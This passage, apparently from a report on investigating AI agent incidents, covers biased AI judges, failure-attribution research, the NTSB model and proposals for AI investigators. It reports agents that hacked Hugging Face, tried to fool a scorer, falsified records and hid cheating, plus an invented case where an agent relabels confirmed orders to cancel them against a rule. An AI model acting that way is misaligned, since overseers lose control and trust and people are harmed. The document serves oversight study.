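The new experiment therefore measures the effect of context on models much more precisely than the earlier ones measured it on people. It doesn't show that models are more biased, since no people took the same test. Its judges also had to decide whether a task had succeeded, which is usually easier to check than whether an agent knew it was doing harm. Brown and colleagues suspect that judges are less swayed by a false note when a test can settle the matter, but their results are mixed. Averaged over the four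 judges, the note led them to reverse about 22% of correct verdicts on software bugs, which had tests, and 21% on web claims, which did not.

Seven of the eight authors work for Amazon. A company that sells agents might welcome evidence that judges condemn good work too readily. However, the paper gives the counts for every judge and dataset, including the one where the bias was reversed. None of the judges was an Amazon model, so the study doesn't show how Amazon's models would have done.

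### Finding the agent and the step

An incident investigator also needs to know where a run went wrong. In research on automated failure attribution, a model reads the log of a failed task and names the agent and step responsible. Much of this research studies failures by teams of agents, in which one agent might search the web while another writes code.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the problem of finding the agent and step responsible for a failure, along with Who&When, a set of 184 failures labelled by three experts. The best method for finding the agent, showing GPT-4o the whole log at once, was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step, showing the log one step at a time, was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

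Models have improved since then, partly because researchers give them better evidence. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded both what each agent received and what it wrote in 220 failures. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports some of the year's highest overall scores, using a method that first filters out irrelevant parts of the log. The studies use different methods and data, so the table is not a strict ranking.

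| Study and evidence | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 (best method for each) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution*, filtered log | 72.3% | 50.0% |

Finding the agent at fault is easier than finding the step because there are fewer agents than steps. One system in Who&When has five agents and logs of up to 130 steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times, so a model can name the wrong step and still get the agent right. Finding the step also depends more on context, which is why leaving out the agents' inputs reduced step accuracy much more than agent accuracy. When only one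 agent was involved, as at PocketOS, an investigator learns nothing from naming it, so only the step score is relevant.

### What a "decisive error" assumes

These scores depend on each failure having one correct answer. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. This is the but-for test with an added rule that selects the earliest mistake when several qualify.

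Suppose a research agent invents a figure at step 10, and a checking agent overlooks it at step 12. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the research agent is to blame. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure became inevitable. Because they expect a checker to catch such errors, they would blame the checking agent. One team could therefore mark a model's answer right while the other marks the same answer wrong.

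Naming a single step also leaves out causes that aren't in the log, such as the furniture retailer's broken backup. Knowing who would have to fix a failure is often more useful than knowing the step number. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) sorted 20 failures of a financial research agent this way, and 13 were the responsibility of whoever wrote the agent's instructions.

Human experts find the labelling difficult too. The three who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15–30% of their answers. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators agreed closely on runs averaging 29 steps (kappa 0.91) but less so on coding runs averaging 120 steps (kappa 0.67).

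Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and could verify a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up while the goal was still within reach, so the decisive step was labeled near the end by convention. A rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, scored 67–96% on their data.

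Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced the labels with a measurement. They restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, to find the step where its chance of success fell most. They then asked GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and two older OpenAI models to name the first mistake in each run. Only seven of the 188 answers named the step with the biggest fall. At about two-thirds of the named steps that the researchers tested, the chance of success had not fallen at all.

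The first mistake may not be the most damaging one, so some of this mismatch is expected. A human annotator also struggled, with no fall at five of the ten steps tested. But the two GPT-6 models again leaned towards finding fault, each reporting a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, while the human did so in only one.

Restarts can locate an unusual lapse but may miss a bad habit, because the measurement compares each action with what the agent usually does. If the retailer's agent almost always deletes old-looking tables without opening them, its chance of avoiding harm is close to zero from the start, and no step will show a fall.

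### Favouritism and unstated reasons

Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which models favoured their own output. In their own tests, Sonnet held to its verdicts better than Opus on all five datasets. They saw a possible sign of favouritism in two of them, where Sonnet had produced the runs, but the other three used runs from a variety of models, so Sonnet may simply be harder to sway. Tapwal and colleagues found that models often preferred summaries by language models to those by older software, but often because the summaries were better. Researchers need to know which work is better before they can show favouritism.

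An AI judge's written reasons may not reveal what influenced its choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older models choose between pairs of answers or stories. They attached labels to each pair, such as dates of 1950 and 2025, and then swapped them. Swapping the dates on stories changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story by 71 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. Swapping them on factual answers shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. Some models mentioned the dates on factual questions, but the dates still affected their choices.

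The judge that deferred to an expert about the customer records was at least open about it, but an investigator can't count on that.

### What investigators can do with a model

A human examiner who has heard about a confession can't forget it, but investigators can start a fresh copy of a model that has never seen it. They can give one copy the transcript alone and another the transcript with the press coverage, and measure how much the coverage changes the finding. However, training may have exposed even a fresh copy to news reports about the incident, or given it habits it shares with the model under investigation.

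Investigators can also run many blind copies of a model at little cost, but this reduces only the errors that vary from copy to copy. Suppose every copy misreads the same 10% of transcripts and has an independent 10% chance of misreading each of the others. A single copy will be wrong 19% of the time. A majority vote of five copies cuts this to about 11%, but even a thousand copies can't get it below 10%.

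Shen and colleagues' results suggest that the shared errors can be large. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer three times in 19 of 20 runs, although its answers rarely matched the measured fall. It also agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol in 52 of 57 runs, so using both models adds little to using one. Using models from different developers may help, but not if some are much weaker. When Brown and colleagues had three models classify the judges' failures, the majority vote matched human labels 74% of the time, while Opus alone matched them 77% of the time. It may be more useful to have people read the transcripts on which copies of a model disagree than to decide the answer by vote.

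Another inexpensive test is to change the order of the evidence. One copy could read the tool calls before the chain of thought, and another could read them afterwards. If they reach different conclusions, the order mattered. In *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a small open model judged pairs of answers in both orders, and in English it gave the same verdict only 63% of the time. That figure is rough because the test used just ten original answers per language, but the method would work with any judge.

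Finally, investigators can measure a model's error rate by giving it cases with known answers, as Houston's laboratory does with its analysts. They can easily make many such cases by planting errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the altered run only if it failed.

Planted errors can look different from natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in two of the systems in Who&When Pro, a simple word-counting program could pick out the planted error 95–100% of the time using each step's reasoning separately, without checking one step against another as a real investigator would have to. In one of those systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on these cases scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by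 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

On another benchmark with both planted and natural errors, a similar program found 66% of the planted ones but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural errors, so testing on planted cases doesn't always overestimate a judge's accuracy. Investigators should also test with natural failures whose causes they have confirmed by other means, and with successful runs to count false alarms. They should add a misleading note to some of the cases, because a judge that is accurate on a clean transcript may not be accurate once someone has suggested an answer. Planting a known motive is much harder than planting a known error, so these tests will be better at measuring how well a model finds what an agent did than how well it judges whether the agent knew it was wrong.

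## Public accident investigators and the proposals for AI

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline and the manufacturer agree. People who want a public investigator for AI incidents often have this agency in mind. A newer body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, investigated computer intrusions with much weaker powers and lasted three years.

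### How the NTSB works

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also houses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator of airlines. This was awkward because a regulator's mistakes can contribute to the crashes the board investigates. Congress made the board fully independent in 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The NTSB says they serve fixed, staggered terms and the law requires a balance between the political parties.

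The board can't make rules, so it recommends changes to the FAA, which sometimes rejects them (Signature Resolution, 2025). But the board can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce records or give evidence, so a company can't stop an investigation by refusing to help.

Courts can't admit the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Lawyers may still use the factual reports that its investigators write, so the ban mainly covers the board's conclusions. The ban gives companies less reason to fight over how the board words its findings. American companies that suffer data breaches have no such protection, and many of their lawyers prefer investigators to write nothing down.

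The NTSB investigates about 2,000 aviation cases a year and about 500 on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. NTSB's *The Party System* explains how about 400 employees manage this. The board invites organisations with useful expertise, such as the manufacturer, the airline or a union, to join an investigation as "parties". Parties may send only people with technical knowledge that the board needs. The board excludes plaintiffs, lawyers and insurers. The FAA is always a party to aviation cases.

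The parties' experts work in groups, each under a chairman who writes a factual report. Every party in the group checks that report for errors, and the board puts it on a public docket. NTSB staff then analyse the facts without the parties. A company that wants a different conclusion can submit one, which also becomes public. The board's five members vote on the probable cause at an open meeting, where the parties can't talk to them.

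OpenAI had more influence over the METR and Redwood report than the NTSB's rules would have allowed, since its comments led the investigators to change more than factual errors. Under those rules, OpenAI could have corrected the facts but would have had to publish its objections to the analysis under its own name.

### Tesla and Boeing break the rules

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang died when his Tesla Model X crashed in Mountain View, California, while Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was steering. Tesla became a party to the NTSB's investigation and signed an agreement not to release information about it. Tesla published crash data anyway, and on 6 April the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, phoned Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to explain the rules. About four days later, Tesla issued another statement. The NTSB (2018) called it incomplete and speculative, and revoked Tesla's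 party status.

Tesla said it had chosen to leave the investigation. Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash* quotes the company's complaint that the agreement stopped it from giving the public information about Autopilot, a restriction Tesla thought was bad for safety. Tesla also accused the board of being "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety" (Fortune, 2018).

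The complaint has some merit, since an early warning might have helped other drivers. But Tesla was using its freedom to blame the dead driver, and it held the data anyone would have needed to contradict it.

The investigation went on without Tesla as a party. In February 2020 the NTSB found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of its limitations, and that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. It also blamed Tesla's weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention. So Tesla had been partly right about the driver but had left out its own contribution. The board could not force Tesla to respond to its recommendations, and Sumwalt complained at the time that Tesla had not replied to those made more than two years before, after an earlier Autopilot crash.

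Boeing broke the same rule in June 2024, when an executive gave journalists unpublished details of an investigation and suggested possible causes. The investigation concerned a door plug, a panel that had blown out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight that January. According to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), the company had described the investigation as a search for the individual responsible for work on the door plug. The board replied that it was looking for the probable cause, not for someone to blame. Focusing on one factory worker would have suited Boeing, much as the "user error" explanation suited Amazon.

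The NTSB stopped giving Boeing information from its investigation, barred the company from questioning witnesses at a hearing, and passed details of the breach to prosecutors. It threatened to remove Boeing as a party to the investigation but did not. ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* suggests that the agency may have needed the expertise of Boeing's staff, and notes that the agency cannot fine the company.

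In June 2025 the board blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that weak oversight by the FAA had contributed. It reached these findings even though Boeing and the FAA had both been parties to the investigation. Boeing had never recorded who removed the plug in the factory, so there was no record for the board to obtain. Likewise, a subpoena could not produce an AI agent's transcript that nobody had kept.

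### Depending on the company under investigation

The system's oldest weakness is that the parties know more than the board. By the late 1990s, the board's chairman, Jim Hall, had commissioned a study from RAND, a research institute, because he was worried about conflicts of interest. Salon (1999) explained that the NTSB was getting much of its information from companies that the victims' families might sue. Supporters of the system replied that every party had a conflict of interest, so their biases would balance out.

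The result was *Safety in the Skies* (2000), in which Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues concluded that the party system usually worked well, but that its conflicts of interest could threaten an investigation's integrity or make people doubt it. They were also concerned about the board's lack of training, equipment and facilities. An investigator who knows too little can't tell when a company's engineers have left something out. Their recommendations included strengthening the party process and broadening the statement of causation, which would make it easier to name several causes.

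Biases would be less likely to balance out in many AI incidents. After a plane crash, the manufacturer has reason to blame the pilots, and their union has reason to blame the manufacturer. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face knew what had happened on its own servers, but only OpenAI knew how it had trained the agents, so no other party could have contradicted it on that. Some experts quoted by the Congressional Research Service want the NTSB to rely more on government laboratories and universities. An AI board could do the same if those laboratories had people who could investigate the latest models.

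### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it started work in 2022. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security and, unlike the NTSB, had no staff of full-time investigators. Its members were senior officials and people from the security industry, who kept their usual jobs while serving.

Its best-known investigation was into a break-in at Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. That September, Microsoft published an account saying that the key had probably ended up in a file that a system saved when it crashed, and that the hackers had probably found it there. Microsoft later realised that it had no evidence of a crash file containing the key, and told the board in November that the published account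 was inaccurate. But it did not correct the account until March 2024, when the board was finishing its work and had repeatedly asked about a correction.

In its April 2024 report, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and said that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. Companies can get a cause wrong in good faith, as Anthropic did in July 2026. Microsoft's more serious failure was to let customers go on believing an explanation that it no longer believed. Anthropic published its correction about six weeks after its first account, while Microsoft took about six months and needed prompting.

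The board was able to do this without subpoena power because Microsoft cooperated. A large supplier to the government has good reason to cooperate with it, but a start-up might not. Biden's order had told the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered government networks through a supplier's software. The board instead reviewed a flaw in widely used software, and it never investigated the SolarWinds attack.

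The board's industry members brought expertise but also conflicts of interest. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, a Microsoft competitor, and another member replaced her for the Microsoft review, which removed one obvious conflict. Replacing conflicted members would be harder for AI, where a board of practising experts might have to exclude most of its members from any case involving a leading developer.

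In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board had been reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, and never finished. Congress had never put the board into law, so the department could close it with a memo, whereas closing the NTSB would take an act of Congress.

### Who would investigate AI incidents

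Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. According to a summary in Common Dreams, the investigator would have its own staff, examine the systems involved, and compel companies to hand over documents and testimony. It would open a case only when an incident met clear criteria, and could not extend the investigation to the rest of the company. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that a company did not face several investigations at once. This would fix most of the problems with the terms at OpenAI, because the company would no longer decide the dates, the questions or whether the investigators could return.

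In July 2026, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or review the most serious investigations. The proposal relies on developers to cooperate. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so any investigator would have to choose which ones to investigate.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, described its investigators' findings. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he told senators the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that effort. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined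 to appear. The senators therefore learned about the incident largely from METR, which relied on evidence that OpenAI had agreed to share.

Senators also wrote to OpenAI. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reported that Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, had sent 16 questions. A Senate committee can issue subpoenas, but it is a poor substitute for investigators who can spend weeks reading transcripts. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission like the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, along with independent reviewers embedded in the companies. The commission would recommend a role for the government, which might include creating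 a permanent investigator.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed rules on independence. Private auditors would check developers' safety claims regularly, and again after a serious incident. They would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The paper also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since the frauds of the early 2000s.

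Under their plan, the company might still pay its auditor. They say only that researchers should urgently explore other payment models. Gujarat's system of randomly assigned, centrally paid auditors is one such model. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two impossible at present. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Some of the paper's 48 authors, including Painter, work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, so they have an interest in demand for audits as well as experience of doing them.

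The White House chose a voluntary arrangement. Companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

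In July a bipartisan group of six House members proposed compulsory security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three other proposals: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the four proposals had become law by 4 December.

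| Proposal | Who chooses the investigator | Who pays | Powers | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena's federal investigator | The government | The government | Can compel documents and testimony | Findings, with some confidential material protected by law |
| METR's proposal, as tried at OpenAI | The developer and the investigators, by agreement | Donors, with free credits from the developer | Whatever the agreement allows | A report that the developer can redact |
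| Brundage and colleagues' auditors | The company, on standard terms | Mainly the company, until a better model is found | Deep access under a contract | A summary or redacted report; the board and sometimes regulators get the full one |
| White House Accord | The company | The company | Whatever the contract allows | No duty to publish appears to have been announced |
| House audit bill | Commerce accredits the auditors | Probably the developer | The law would require the audit | Not yet clear |
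| SAFE AI Act | The government | The government | Evaluators inside the company; the regulator can block models | Not yet clear |

The last four are mainly ways of checking a company before something goes wrong. An auditor or regulator that approved a developer's safeguards would also be a bad choice to investigate why they failed, since it might have to criticise its own work. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid this conflict. An investigator inside the Commerce Department would have the same conflict if the department had allowed the release of the model involved in the incident.

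Another option is to leave investigation to the courts. Hawley has promised a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Liu reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor, asked senators to consider strict liability where an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a victim has to show that the agent caused the harm but not that the developer was careless. That would spare victims much of the argument about safeguards, but nobody would have to establish in court what the developer should change.

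### What the reporting laws ask about cause

A public investigator has to hear about an incident first. Plane crashes are hard to hide, but Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knows about the hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents only because the companies disclosed it, and that no independent institution would have discovered it. (Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for licensed private verifiers. A bill to create them was advancing in California, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.)

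*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of laws that require some incident reports. One of the laws is not yet in force.

- California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report has to include a short, plain description of the incident and the reason it qualifies, but not a finding about its cause.
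- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition and gives developers 72 hours.
- The European Union's AI Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days for "high-risk" systems, depending on the harm. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone its main requirements for most of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

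The European law deals with cause most directly. The provider of a high-risk system must report an incident once it has established that the system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A voluntary code for general-purpose models also calls for a root cause analysis. In each case the company writes the first account. A provider that doubts its system was responsible could, in good faith, take a long time to reach the finding that starts the reporting deadline.

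California's definition would also miss many agent incidents. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody but tried to fool an automated scorer, so whether the attack on Hugging Face had to be reported would depend largely on OpenAI's own judgement of the risk. The deletion at PocketOS would clearly not qualify.

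In September OpenAI proposed its own system for reporting incidents publicly, with outside auditors for complex cases. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the company announced the proposal after identifying six more incidents. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed such openness but told Curi that it depended on the companies' goodwill.

### Objections to a public investigator

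Critics doubt that the government could find enough qualified people. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise. Independent experts are few and often know one another. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined only after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to join METR. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would reduce such conflicts but also exclude some of the people who best understand the models.

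The party system offers a partial answer. The NTSB does not employ an expert on every aircraft part, because Boeing's engineers can explain Boeing's parts. An AI board could likewise have a developer's staff explain the developer's systems, but do the analysis itself. It would still need enough experts of its own to notice a misleading explanation, and Lebow and colleagues doubted that even the NTSB had invested enough in its own expertise.

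A second objection is that public investigations are slow. The NTSB took more than 17 months to investigate the Boeing door plug and 23 to investigate the Tesla crash. After that long, a developer might have replaced the model several times. But the NTSB normally publishes its first factual findings within weeks, and an AI board could do the same. Preserving evidence would be more urgent. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack by the time METR and Redwood wanted to run it. Arnold and Llerena point out that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident. An equivalent rule for AI would cover the transcripts, the tool logs and a working copy of the model.

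Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since details of a break-in can help other attackers and details of training can help competitors. The NTSB already leaves proprietary information out of its public docket where appropriate. An AI board would need to leave out more, and might have to publish some findings without the evidence for them. Readers of METR's redacted reports already face this problem. But the board, as a public body, would decide what to withhold under criteria set by law, and would have less to gain than a company from hiding an embarrassing passage.

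A government might, however, benefit from hiding other things. Several senators at the September hearing worried that slowing American AI development would let China take the lead, and a government that shares this worry may not want a report that leads to a pause. A government could also use a subpoena to punish a company it dislikes. The NTSB's fixed terms and party balance are meant to prevent such pressure, but they don't guarantee independence. President Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended.

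Private investigators funded by donors would be harder for a president to dismiss, but a developer can refuse to give them access. Arnold and Llerena propose that the federal body work with groups such as METR. This would help with both problems if the law also let those groups publish their own conclusions. Otherwise the government could keep an outside expert's disagreement out of the report, just as U.S. Forensic kept its inspecting engineer's conclusion from the owners of a flooded house.

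## A proposed procedure for investigating an agent incident

This procedure combines the working methods of forensic laboratories with the experiments that researchers run on models, and nobody has tested the combination. No organisation appears to have investigated a real agent incident by releasing evidence to its analysts in stages, or by hiding one analyst's finding from another. The nearest precedents are auditing games, in which one team trains models with hidden faults and another team looks for them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which the hidden fault was deliberate underperformance on tests. The researchers tried several promising methods only after the game, when they knew which models had the fault, and they caution that the results are weak evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

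In an invented example, a company that supplies hospitals with dressings and syringes has just moved to new ordering software. On a Friday evening, a manager asks an agent to cancel any duplicate orders left over from the move. By Saturday morning, the agent has cancelled 60 orders that hospitals were waiting for, and two hospitals have postponed operations. The supplier rents the agent from a vendor, which runs it on another company's model.

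The table lists the steps of the procedure and the support for each. "By analogy" means that the evidence comes from another field.

| Step | Kind of support | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs, files and exact model version | Practical | METR and Redwood could not rerun the model that OpenAI had deactivated |
| Appoint investigators whom no interested party picked | By analogy | The Gujarat trial, which also changed how auditors were paid and checked |
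| Give the file to a case manager who does no analysis | By analogy | Houston's laboratory does something similar but has not measured the effect |
| Write down rival causes before reading | By analogy, and weak | A grid of rival explanations made no significant difference in a German experiment |
| Release the evidence in a fixed order | Experimental for the problem, mostly by analogy for the remedy | Irrelevant details sway human examiners and AI judges, but few studies test whether a better order helps |
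| Record a finding and a confidence level at each stage, and log every change | By analogy | Terry Green's first reading of the Madrid fingerprint exposed his later changes |
| Give a second analyst the file without the first finding | By analogy | Blind rechecks would have caught every false match in the FBI-sponsored study |
| Test the leading causes by resampling | Experimental | Anthropic's reruns showed which changes stopped its models |
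| Publish the terms, redactions, dissent and what would change the finding | Practical | METR already publishes its terms and describes redactions |

### Saving the evidence before it disappears

Much of the evidence about an agent exists only if somebody arranged to record it. Amazon Web Services (2026) reports that customers lack logs of prompts, histories of model versions and records of agents' decisions. American companies now have another reason to keep such records. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a Justice Department memorandum of 3 December. Prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and what people told it to do. The memorandum creates no new legal duty, but a company may have to justify an agreement under which its model provider stores nothing.

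Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, recommend first collecting whatever will disappear soonest. Their list starts with the memory of the chips running the model, which investigators can seldom recover, and then the context window, which is all the text the model is given at each step. Network traffic, the host computer's memory, logs, document stores and the agent's saved records follow, in that order. The model and its training data come last because they change least. They may also explain the most, but usually only the developer has them.

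The supplier therefore copies the transcript, the agent's files and settings, and the ordering database before it restarts anything, because a restart can erase evidence. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, by comparing copies of its disk before and after each action. Session transcripts were the richest evidence, but OpenClaw also wrote logs to a temporary folder, which many computers empty when they restart.

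On the same day, the supplier asks the vendor and the developer to stop deleting their records. *AI Investigations* (2026), an unsigned playbook, recommends naming the account and the period in the request. Telling the supplier's own staff to preserve records isn't enough, because the software may keep overwriting its logs, as K&L Gates' *Preserving AI Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) warns. Logs for an agent that can cancel a hospital's order should be kept for longer from the start, as Ezell and colleagues suggest for agents that do risky work such as making purchases.

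For each file, the supplier also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents, and sends the codes to someone outside the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes doing this continuously while agents work, but so far it offers only an illustrative scenario. A hash can show that nobody has altered a record since it was made, but not that the record was true. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records as they worked, so the ordering software should write its own log somewhere the agent can't reach. METR, a nonprofit, recommends in a post listed in its *Updates* that the tools that record agents' behaviour be treated as security-critical infrastructure.

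The exact model is harder to secure because a provider can update it without telling customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe "model version attestation" as a missing capability. They want a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a model's behaviour to its version, settings and retrieved documents. For now, the supplier has to ask the developer to keep a working copy and trust that it is the right one.

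If the developer has withdrawn the model, the investigators can test its successor, but they should trust the results much less. Mythos 5.1, for example, did serious harm far less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated exercise.

### Stopping the harm without settling the cause

On Saturday morning, the supplier's staff need to know what happened so they can restore the orders and warn the right hospitals. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, places collecting evidence and shutting down the agent in the same stage of the response. The two can conflict, since shutting down the agent may erase its memory. The supplier can first stop the harm by cancelling the agent's access to the ordering system, then copy the agent's state and shut it down. If copying would prolong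 the harm, the supplier has to shut the agent down without saving that evidence.

The people who contain the incident should not analyse it. They write down what they did and what they think happened, and the case manager keeps their opinions from the analysts until the last stage.

A company may also want to explain itself publicly before anyone has analysed the evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, notes that a developer can get to the evidence fastest but has strong reasons to rush to a conclusion. It suggests questions for the first hours, such as whether the model evaded monitoring and whether an outsider received dangerous information. Investigators can start investigating these without deciding what the model intended. Likewise, the supplier can tell hospitals which orders it lost and explain why later. Anthropic could have warned its victims just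 as quickly in July without claiming to know what its models believed.

### Appointing the investigators and listing the causes

A body with no stake in the result, such as a regulator, draws a case manager and two analysts at random from a list of qualified people. The supplier, the vendor and the developer pay a fixed fee into a common account before the draw. They can object to a name only by documenting a conflict of interest.

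The case manager holds the whole file and decides when the analysts see each part. This gives one person a lot of influence, so the case manager logs everything withheld, and an analyst can request an item by explaining why it is necessary. The case manager also mixes in decoys, which are transcripts from nights when the agent did the same job without trouble.

Before reading the evidence, each analyst lists the possible causes and what would count against each one. The agent might have mistaken live orders for duplicates or knowingly broken a rule. The manager might have given it the wrong list, or the new software might have shown it false information. An attacker might have planted instructions in a document. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that manipulated text may exist only while the agent is running, so an investigator who has not saved the context could wrongly rule out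 an attack.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by the researchers behind model forensics, argues that investigators need the chain of thought to form hypotheses. That is a good reason to let the analysts add causes later, if they note the evidence that suggested each one. The early list still shows which explanations they considered before the agent offered its own.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends learning the full context at the start, including the prompts, the tools and the scoring, which seems to conflict with staged release. The guide is mainly for researchers checking whether a test worked, and they need to know how the test works to do that. An incident analyst also needs to know how the tools work, so the case manager explains them at the start. The case manager can share the agent's instructions later,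 once the analyst has recorded what the agent did.

### Releasing the evidence in stages

The order follows the logic of sequential unmasking. Records of actions come first because they leave the least room for interpretation, and the parties' arguments come last. The table shows the first analyst's record in the supplier's case.

| Stage | What the analyst sees | Estimated chance that the agent knowingly evaded a rule |
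|---|---|---|
| Actions and system state | The agent opens a staff note about the new software. The software refuses to cancel an order because it is "confirmed". The agent changes 60 orders to "draft" and cancels them | No estimate yet |
| Instructions and permissions | The system prompt forbids cancelling confirmed orders without a manager's approval. The agent's account lets it change an order's status | 75% |
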